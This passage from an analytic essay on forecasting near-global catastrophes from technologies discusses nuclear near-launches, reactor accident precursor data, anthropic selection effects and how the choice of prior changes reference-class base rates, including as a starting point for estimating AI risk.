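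The number of near-launches is therefore much less informative than how close each came to war. In June 1980, the satellites and radars showed no attack, and nobody had asked the president for a decision. On B-59, far fewer safeguards remained. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks a more complete list of close calls could help set a lower bound on nuclear risk, but that case studies can't provide precise estimates. Even the lower bound requires a realistic estimate of each incident's chance of escalation.

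Engineers can better judge how close an event came to disaster when they have data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an accident precursor programme since 1979. When something goes wrong at a nuclear power station, the commission's analysts calculate the chance of damage to the reactor core, given the failures that occurred, the failure rates of the remaining equipment and the likely errors of the crew. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

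This figure serves the same purpose as an escalation probability but has much better support. Engineers can test a pump repeatedly, and dozens of similar reactors provide thousands of years of combined operation. Engineers can also check estimates against that record. The programme's first report, in 1982, implied one severe accident for every 220 to 590 years of reactor operation. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a severe accident. Even the lower rate implies about seven over that period, so either the estimate was too high or the industry became much safer after Three Mile Island.

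Nuclear deterrence has no comparable data. Hellman points out that a pump either works or fails, whereas crises vary in severity and depend on human decisions. He suggests using war games to estimate how likely the steps that have never happened are, and mentions one game that ended in global nuclear war, according to an American general in 2018. Such games can reveal paths to war that planners had missed. But the players know that nobody will die, so the share of games that end badly is weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

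### The symmetry rule

A forecaster who counts near misses for fission must also look for them in the history of every other technology in the class. Otherwise fission may score higher only because people have searched its history more carefully. For every technology, a near miss should count only if it could have led to a near-global catastrophe, and its score should be the chance that it would have.

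For many technologies the search will be short. A railway accident can kill hundreds of people, but it could not plausibly kill 800 million. Electricity deserves more attention, since a powerful solar storm narrowly missed the Earth in July 2012 and could have damaged power grids across several continents. Few people would expect that to kill a tenth of humanity, but the forecaster should enter a small chance if there is a reason for one.

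Biotechnology needs the most careful search. In 1977, an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s began to spread again, and its close genetic match to old samples suggests that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The strain was mild, so it was very unlikely to cause a near-global catastrophe. A forecaster would have to ask whether laboratories had similar accidents with more dangerous pathogens, and how many they never reported.

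The rule must also avoid counting one incident twice. The false alarm of June 1980 was a computer failure, and bombers would have taken part in any war that followed, so the incident could be partly counted under both computers and airplanes. The simplest solution is to count each near miss under the technology that would have killed the most people, which in this case is fission. The forecaster should then apply that convention to everything else in the class.

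Few people recorded harmless accidents with old technologies. A blank record for bronze or the water wheel is still fairly reassuring, since neither gave anyone an obvious way to kill a tenth of humanity in a few years. For biotechnology, a blank record might mean only that nobody has looked. A forecaster who can't search for near misses should score every technology, including fission, on outcomes alone and state that the result leaves near misses out.

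## Whether survival hides part of the danger

Hellman and Barrett's team both treat the absence of a nuclear war as weak evidence about the danger. That inference may suffer from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look back at the record. If a nuclear war in 1962 would have killed everyone, anyone who studies the Cold War will find that it ended without one, whether the chance of war was 1% or 99%.

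In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg gives an example from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour, engineers counted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

The blog post *We live in the luckiest timeline* concludes that people can get "basically zero insight" into existential risks from having survived them. If that is right, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the risk of nuclear war from eighty years without one.

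### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom worked out the effect mainly for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. Geologists estimate how often these happen partly from craters and ash. But nobody could find the crater of a 100 km asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that nobody can see because it would have left no observers.

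Let *P* be the chance that a disaster happens in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Observers exist afterwards if there was no disaster, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there was one and humanity survived, which has probability *PQ*. The chance that observers find a disaster in their past is therefore

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, the chance that survivors find such an eruption in their past is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

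They list three conditions for the bias: the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain enough, and estimates of that frequency come largely from records on Earth. Nuclear war meets the last two, but most projections of it leave many survivors, so it is doubtful that it meets the first.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it shows a bias in estimates of risk. The formula takes the chance of disaster as known and calculates what survivors will probably find in the record. A forecaster has to do the reverse and estimate the chance from the record.

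To illustrate his argument, suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods, finds one eruption in its past, and had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
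| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Someone who takes survival for granted looks only at the middle row, which favours the more dangerous hypothesis by about four to one. Ćirković and colleagues describe this effect. But survival favours the safer hypothesis, a chance of 1 in 11, by about 280 to one. Taken together, the evidence favours the safer hypothesis, which matches the rate in the record, by about 72 to one. Thomas shows that in general the two effects cancel, so the forecaster reaches the same estimate as the plain historical frequency gives. *Against anthropic shadow*, a forum discussion, reaches the same result less formally.

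This works only if survival is evidence, which Thomas illustrates with another example. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their freedom from fatal heart attacks is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found ten such people whether or not the diet helped. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Nobody selected the Earth for having survived the Cold War, yet those who invoke the anthropic shadow treat humanity like the first group.

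Thomas also imagines a Martian who has the same information about the Earth's history but would have existed whatever happened here. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that the risk was lower. An Earthling with the same records has no relevant evidence that the Martian lacks, so it would be odd for them to reach different estimates. The Earthling could not have observed humanity's extinction, but Thomas thinks people should judge by the evidence they have, not by what other evidence they could have had. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* raises a related doubt about why being alive should get special treatment among all the facts that history could have changed.

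### Two hypotheses about the Cold War

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a nuclear war over the whole period was either 50% or 5%, and at first considers the two equally likely. The average is 27.5%.

Under ordinary updating, the forecaster compares the probability of the actual outcome, no war, under each hypothesis. It was 0.50 under the high-risk hypothesis and 0.95 under the low-risk one. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, so the odds of high risk fall from even to about 0.53 to 1, a probability of 34%. The estimated chance of war falls to 20.5%.

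A contested rule instead weights each outcome by the number of observers it leaves. Ćirković and colleagues use *Q* in the formula for the chance that humanity survives at all, but under this rule it can stand for the share of observers left after a war, for example 40%.

- If the risk was 50%, peace has a weight of 0.50 and war a weight of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Peace therefore accounts for 0.50/0.70, or 0.714, of the observers.
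- If the risk was 5%, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, and peace accounts for 0.95/0.97, or 0.979.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.714/0.979, or 0.73.

If a war would leave no observers, any observer would see a record of peace under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the record would not be evidence for either hypothesis.

| Method | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the high-risk hypothesis | Estimated chance of war |
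|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 0.53 | 34% | 20.5% |
| Contested rule, 90% of observers left | 0.55 | 36% | 21.0% |
| Contested rule, 40% left | 0.73 | 42% | 24.0% |
| Contested rule, 20% left | 0.84 | 46% | 25.6% |
| Contested rule, none left | 1 | 50% | 27.5% |

A war that barely qualified as a near-global catastrophe would leave 90% of observers, so the contested rule would hardly change the answer. The 20% row is close to the worst famine projection of Xia and her colleagues. Even *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a forum post that warns against trusting a lucky record, puts deaths in an all-out war at around 70% and calls such a war "probably not existential".

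The number of survivors should also be adjusted to include the children they would have had. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a blog post on whether mutually assured destruction kept the peace, compares today's population with what it would be now if the war had happened. Any population recovery since the war would raise the share of observers and bring the contested rule closer to ordinary updating.

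### The disputed assumption

The contested rule assumes that being alive after the Cold War is no evidence of how dangerous it was. Under the rule, war and peace are weighted by their number of observers within each hypothesis, but the hypotheses themselves are not. If a war would leave 40% of observers alive, the expected share of observers is 70% under the high-risk hypothesis and 97% under the low-risk one. Someone who counts being alive as evidence therefore multiplies the rule's ratio of 0.73 by 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, which gives the ordinary answer of 0.53. This correction restores the ordinary answer for any share of survivors.

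Our planet's avoidance of war is evidence for the lower risk, even if many other planets exist. In defence of the assumption, one could argue that if the universe contains a vast number of planets like ours, all with the same risk, some observers will survive under either hypothesis, so being among them tells us nothing. But suppose that 100 planets have the high risk and 100 have the low one. About 50 of the first hundred and 95 of the second will avoid war, so a person who knows only that their own planet avoided it should put the odds of high risk to low risk at 50 to 95, which is again 0.53.

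*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, another blog post, mentions mixed universes like this one but does not rely on them. SSA is the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers. If those observers include people who lived before the Cold War, a person is more likely to live after it when more people survive it, so living after it is evidence that the risk was low. The contested rule has to leave out the earlier people, which is hard to justify.

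Thomas acknowledges that his answer also depends on an assumption. He holds that in ordinary situations people should match their confidence to the known chances, so someone who knew that the risk of war was 50% should have been 50% confident of war, however many people would have survived it. The alternative is for people to match their confidence to the chances in an imagined state in which they don't yet know who they are. The two approaches can conflict. If Jacob exists in two possible worlds, one with 10 people and the other with 100, a person is ten times as likely to turn out to be Jacob in the smaller world, so learning "I am Jacob" favours that world.

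Thomas keeps the ordinary principle because, without it, even reasoning about a coin toss would depend on how the toss affected the world's population. He expects others to disagree, but his choice seems better. Calculating the result under the contested rule is still worthwhile, since it shows how far off a forecast would be if that choice were wrong.

### Near-launches and selection

Counting near-launches avoids the problem for routine false alarms, because incidents that stop short of war leave all the observers alive. Barrett and colleagues took their rates from NORAD's display conferences, each of which had so small a chance of ending in war that selection can't have removed many of them from the record.

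Survival can bias the record of serious crises, because any of them might have led to a war that left nobody to study it. Sandberg adapts a model by Hellman in which the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and in which a war kills everyone. In his example, tension is as likely to rise as to fall, but survivors see it fall more often than it rises, because most histories in which it rose often have ended in war. The bias is weaker for recent events, and it disappears if the risk of extinction is small.

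The 2010 formula can be used to estimate the size of the effect. If half of all decades contained a crisis, and each crisis had a 50% chance of killing everyone, survivors would find a crisis in only a third of their decades. With a 10% chance, they would find one in 47%, which is too close to half to tell apart in a record of eight decades. Selection therefore matters for the count of crises only if crises were extraordinarily deadly. Thomas's reply also applies here, because a long survival with few crises is evidence that crises were rare.

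Sandberg concludes that estimates of nuclear risk may be too low, but that nobody can measure the bias because it depends on the chance of the final step to war. *Nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed*, a student's research paper, goes further and argues that survival hides a high risk, because so many narrow escapes would be improbable unless selection explained them.

Commenters on *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, point out that many possible wars would have destroyed much of the United States and the Soviet Union but left people alive elsewhere, so selection would not have hidden those wars. *Nuclear war anthropics* also quotes a guess that many of the near misses each had about a 25% chance of ending in war. Suppose there were ten such near misses, and that a war would have left 40% as many observers. The chance of avoiding war all ten times is 0.75¹⁰,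 or 5.6%. Even under the contested rule, only 13% of observers would find no nuclear war in their past. Such high chances therefore fit the record poorly, with or without selection.

Secrecy probably distorts the list of near-launches more than selection does. Like selection, secrecy can make the past seem safer than it was, but it doesn't depend on who survived, and governments can reduce it by opening their archives.

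### What to correct

Freitas-Groff thinks that observers should expect to find low natural risks in their past, but that nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers are "recent enough not to be heavily selected". He is right if the risk so far has been modest, because most possible histories would then still have observers after a few decades. If the risk had been enormous, the selection could be heavy even over that short a time, since a war that killed everyone in 1962 would have left no observers today. The stronger reason for giving selection little weight is that most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

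A forecaster who scores technologies only on outcomes should not correct for survival, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to record it. Survivors of the Black Death, for example, recorded a plague that killed at least a third of Europe.

The main estimate of the chance of nuclear war should come from ordinary updating. A cautious forecaster can also report the result of the contested rule, which in the example raises the estimate from 20.5% to 24.0%. Escalation probabilities need no adjustment because they don't depend on the fact that people survived. The symmetry rule also applies to any correction to fission's score.

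The choice of rule matters much more to a forecaster estimating the chance of human extinction. Under the contested rule, humanity's survival so far is no evidence about that chance, so the forecaster should publish the results under both rules and say which assumption makes them differ.

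## Calculating the base rate with and without fission

Escalation probabilities don't need a correction for survival, so the score of 0.085 from the five near-launches can be used directly in the Jeffreys formula, (*s* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1). That score comes from invented values, so it only illustrates the method. Every technology other than fission scores 0 in the table.

| Reference class | Without fission | Fission scored 0 | Fission scored 0.085 | Fission scored 1 |
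|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of 24, with fission as a 25th entry | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Ten feared inventions, one of them fission | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| Fission as the only entry | 50% | 25% | 29% | 75% |

The ten feared inventions are the ten categories that Freitas-Groff counted, assuming fission is one of them. Without fission, the class in the last row is empty, so its 50% comes entirely from the prior.

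With fission as the 25th entry, the first row works out as follows:

- Fission scored 0: 0.5 / (25 + 1) = 1.9%
- Fission scored 0.085: (0.085 + 0.5) / (25 + 1) = 2.3%
- Fission scored 1: (1 + 0.5) / (25 + 1) = 5.8%

### How far each choice moves the estimate

Adding fission to the list slightly lowers the estimate if fission is scored as having caused no catastrophe. With this formula, a new entry raises the estimate only if its score is higher than the previous estimate, so for the list of 24, fission has to score more than 0.02. Someone who wants to use fission as a warning therefore has to argue that near-launches should raise its score, as well as that it belongs on the list.

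Scoring fission as a full catastrophe nearly triples the estimate, but the choice of reference class can matter more than either decision about fission. Using the ten feared inventions instead of the 25 technologies more than doubles the estimate at every score. A forecaster who uses the ten and gives fission a clean score gets 4.5%, about twice what a forecaster gets from the 25 after counting the near-launches.

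The results in the last row come almost entirely from the prior. The formula starts at 50%, and one case without a catastrophe lowers that to 25%. The calculation uses no other information about fission, so any other single technology that had not caused a catastrophe would give the same result.

The small differences in the first row are well within the uncertainty. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Jeffreys prior as one of two good ways to calculate a range from 40 cases or fewer. Their 95% ranges are:

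| Record | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 0 catastrophes in 24 cases | 0% to 9.8% |
| 0 in 25 | 0% to 9.5% |
| 1 in 25 | 0.4% to 17.2% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 21.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1% to 38.1% |

The same method gives a range of 0% to about 85% for a single clean case. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume that every technology in the class had the same, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. That assumption is implausible for a class that includes both the water wheel and the hydrogen bomb.

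### What a score of 0.085 means

A fractional score is a weighted average of two ways of scoring fission. Scoring it 1 gives 5.77%, and scoring it 0 gives 1.92%. If the first gets a weight of 8.5% and the second the remaining 91.5%, the average is

0.085 × 5.77% + 0.915 × 1.92% = 2.25%

which is what the formula gives for a score of 0.085, before rounding. The score is not an observed count. Nobody observed 8.5% of a catastrophe, and nobody doubts that the Cold War ended without one.

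The correct score for fission is 0 when counting how many technologies have caused a near-global catastrophe. A fraction is appropriate only when estimating how likely they were to cause one. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody still has a clean accident record, but anyone estimating how dangerous his driving is should take the red light into account.

Fission contributes little to the answer to the second question. The numerator of the 2.3% estimate is 0.585, and 0.5 of that is the imaginary half-catastrophe added by the prior. A forecaster who knew the risk of each of the 25 technologies would not need the prior and could average the risks instead. If fission's risk were 8.5% and the others had none, the average would be 0.085 / 25, or 0.34%. The rest of the 2.3% comes from the prior, which allows for what the forecaster doesn't know.

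Both averages also hide how unevenly the risk is spread. On these numbers, fission had a risk of 8.5% and the railway had practically none, so a new technology's risk depends heavily on which of them it resembles.

The score may be too high even if each escalation probability is reasonable. Reactor engineers met this problem when they used near misses to estimate how often a reactor core would suffer severe damage. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) shows that adding up the chances of severe damage from each near miss overestimates how often such damage occurs.

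One reason is double counting. Suppose an accident requires both a power cut and a broken backup generator. If an analyst scores each power cut by the chance that the generator would have failed, and each broken generator by the chance that the power would have gone out, both scores include the same accident. Scoring both the June 1980 false alarm and each crisis has the same problem, because the chance of a false alarm during a crisis is part of the danger of both.

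*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, compared four ways of calculating that frequency for American reactors from 1990 to 1993. It could compare the methods only with one another, because nobody knew the true frequency. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war have the same problem and far less data.

### Other starting assumptions

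The Jeffreys prior is a common choice, but it is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs about technology. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that priors of this kind put half their weight on chances above 50%. Before looking at the record, few people would have given even odds that most general-purpose technologies kill a tenth of humanity.

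Winkler and his colleagues give an example from medicine. A dye that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients. Under the Jeffreys formula, the new dye's estimated risk is 0.5/168, or 0.30%, twice the known risk of the old one. Winkler and his colleagues instead assume beforehand that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one. This is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients, so after the 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate falls to 0.042/195, or 0.022%.

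Forecasters have no older counterpart to compare AI with, but they can see how much the starting assumption matters. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative to Laplace's rule that the British scientist Haldane proposed in 1932. Haldane's rule gives some probability to the hypothesis that the event never happens, while Laplace's rule gives it none, however long the record without the event.

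In a simple version, a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that technologies of this kind never cause a near-global catastrophe, and spreads the other 50% evenly over every possible catastrophe rate. After 24 technologies without such a catastrophe, the probability of "never" rises to 25/26, and the chance that the next technology causes one is 1/26 × 1/26, or 0.15%.

| Starting assumption | 24 without fission | Fission scored 0 | Fission scored 0.085 | Fission scored 1 |
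|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Laplace | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| 50% on "never" | 0.15% | 0.14% | 0.76% | 7.4% |

The 0.76% is the weighted average of the results for scores of 0 and 1, because this version has no formula that accepts a fractional score.

Fission matters much more in the last row. Counting the near-launches multiplies the estimate by five, and counting a full catastrophe multiplies it by about fifty, because a single catastrophe rules out the possibility that such catastrophes never happen.

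Including fission also makes it hard to keep a 50% chance of "never", the hypothesis that no technology in the class could ever cause a near-global catastrophe. An all-out nuclear war probably would cause one. The hypothesis is more believable for the 24 technologies alone, though biotechnology makes it doubtful even there. Including fission may therefore matter most because it removes the best reason for starting with a very low probability of catastrophe. The first table doesn't show this effect because the same prior applies throughout.

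### What the percentage refers to

The 2.3% is the approximate chance that one more technology added to the class would cause a near-global catastrophe, if its recorded history ran about as long as those of the others.

The 2.3% figure is not a yearly risk, because the technologies' histories differ in length. People have used bronze for about 5,000 years and the internet for about 50. Spreading 2.3% evenly over those periods would give a yearly risk of 0.0005% for bronze and 0.05% for the internet, a hundredfold difference that reflects only their ages.

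A forecaster who wants a yearly risk has to count years instead of technologies. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offer a formula for this. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it happens within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

In the 81 years since Hiroshima, no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity, so the formula gives a probability of 1/82, or 1.2%, for such a war in the next year and 50% for the next 81 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula overestimates the probability of an event when there is good reason to expect the event to be rare, because it, too, adds an imaginary event to the record. The 1.2% measures something different from the figures in the first table, though they are similar in size.

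The 2.3% rate is also not a forecast for AI. Using it as one requires arguing that AI is enough like the other members of the class, a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor reject in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Anyone who accepts the comparison still has to adjust the rate for what is known about AI in particular. Freitas-Groff considers reference classes a starting point and suggests adjusting the rates they give by the odds that other arguments imply.

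For example, a chance of 2.3% is odds of about 0.023 to 1. Suppose a forecaster thinks the evidence about AI is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The odds rise to about 0.115 to 1, a chance of 10%. If the evidence were instead five times as likely without a catastrophe, the chance would fall to 0.5%. The factor of five is invented, but a disagreement of that size about AI itself would change the estimate more than most of the choices in the first table.

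### Common errors

Some people change the inclusion rule after seeing the result. The usual signs are an exception that fits only one technology, or a published list that others can't reproduce by applying the rule.

A change of rule can also produce a false trend unintentionally. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes how the US reactor regulator's criteria for near misses changed over the years. The regulator's programme identified 63 near misses in 1987 and 32 in 1988, but the 1988 figure includes only events with more than a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the core. Only 33 of the 1987 events met that standard, so the comparable counts are 33 and 32. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection criteria and the models changed so much.

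Scoring near misses for only one entry breaks the symmetry rule. A list with this error has a carefully argued fraction beside fission and a 0 beside every other entry, with no record of who searched the other histories for near misses. If a search gave biotechnology a score of 0.05, for instance, the 2.3% would become 0.635/26, or 2.4%.

The reactor programme shows what a fair search involves. American law requires the owner of every commercial reactor to report certain failures. Sattison says that the analysts for the first study went through about 19,400 of these reports, using the same criteria for every plant, and found 169 near misses. No one has searched the histories of the 25 technologies that way.

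Mixing extinction with lesser catastrophes is harder to notice, because the numbers may look reasonable. Suppose one nuclear war in a hundred would kill everyone. With a 17% chance of war, fission would score 0.0017 for extinction, one fiftieth of its score for a near-global catastrophe. But the formula would still give 1.9% instead of 2.3%, because most of the estimate comes from the prior. The error shows only in the wording, when someone counts events that kill a tenth of humanity but reports the result as the chance of extinction, or the reverse.

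The last error is to count each reactor separately in order to reduce the weight of nuclear weapons in the estimate. Suppose someone adds 400 power reactors and one entry for nuclear weapons to the list of 24. Even if a nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity, the estimate would be only 1.5/426, or 0.35%. Readers can spot this error when adding fission sharply increases the number of cases, while electricity, with its thousands of power stations, remains a single entry.

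Sevilla and Erdil describe the same mistake in dividing time into trials. In their example, two seismologists have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. By dividing the same evidence differently, they have unknowingly chosen different priors.

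### Stating the result

The first table adds only fission to the economists' list, which isolates its effect. A published estimate needs an inclusion rule. One possibility is to include every technology that either Lipsey and his co-authors or Ruttan counted as general-purpose in their books. Ruttan's book adds nuclear power and the space industries, so the class has 26 entries. A forecaster who followed that rule could report the result like this:

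The outcome is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The reference class contains the 26 technologies that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005) or Ruttan (2006) counted as general-purpose. Fission is one entry, which covers reactors, atomic bombs and hydrogen bombs. None of the 26 has caused this outcome, so each scores 0. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate is 1.9% per technology over its recorded history, with a 95% range of 0% to 9.1%. Laplace's rule gives 3.6%. Near misses are left out because nobody has searched for them equally carefully in all 26 histories. An illustrative score of 0.085 for fission would raise the Jeffreys estimate to 2.2%, and a score of 1 would raise it to 5.6%. A different class, of ten inventions that could have seemed threatening when new, gives 4.5% with fission scored 0 and 13.6% with fission scored 1. These figures are not yearly risks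 or forecasts for AI.
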